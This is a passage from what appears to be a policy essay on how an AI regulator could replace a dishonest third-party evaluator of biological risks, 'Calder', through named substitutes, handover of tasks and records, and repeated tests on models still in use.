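Scholl also argues that governments have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because they feared having too few left. An AI regulator could be just as reluctant to lose one of its few evaluators for biological risks, but keeping a dishonest one has a downside too, since its reports may reassure people who would otherwise be careful.

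The regulator can prepare by naming a substitute for each important test when it first recognises Calder. Calder would agree in advance to hand over its private tasks, software and records if it lost recognition. The substitute should practise the test on at least one archived model a year, because it may otherwise discover too late that it can't run it.

The regulator could also let Calder's experts keep working after withdrawing recognition from Calder. Under the accreditation programme that Brundage and colleagues propose, people without accreditation could still do limited jobs such as technical analysis. A biologist who had no part in Calder's misconduct could therefore work under another evaluator, which would check the results and take responsibility for the report. A government institute could take over Calder's work for a few months if it had suitable staff.

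The new team should first repeat the tests behind Calder's reports on models that people still use, starting with those where an error could do the most harm. Developers planning a launch would have to wait for the substitute or release their model without an accredited test. If the law allowed such a release, the regulator should require them to tell users that no accredited evaluator had tested the model for biological risks.
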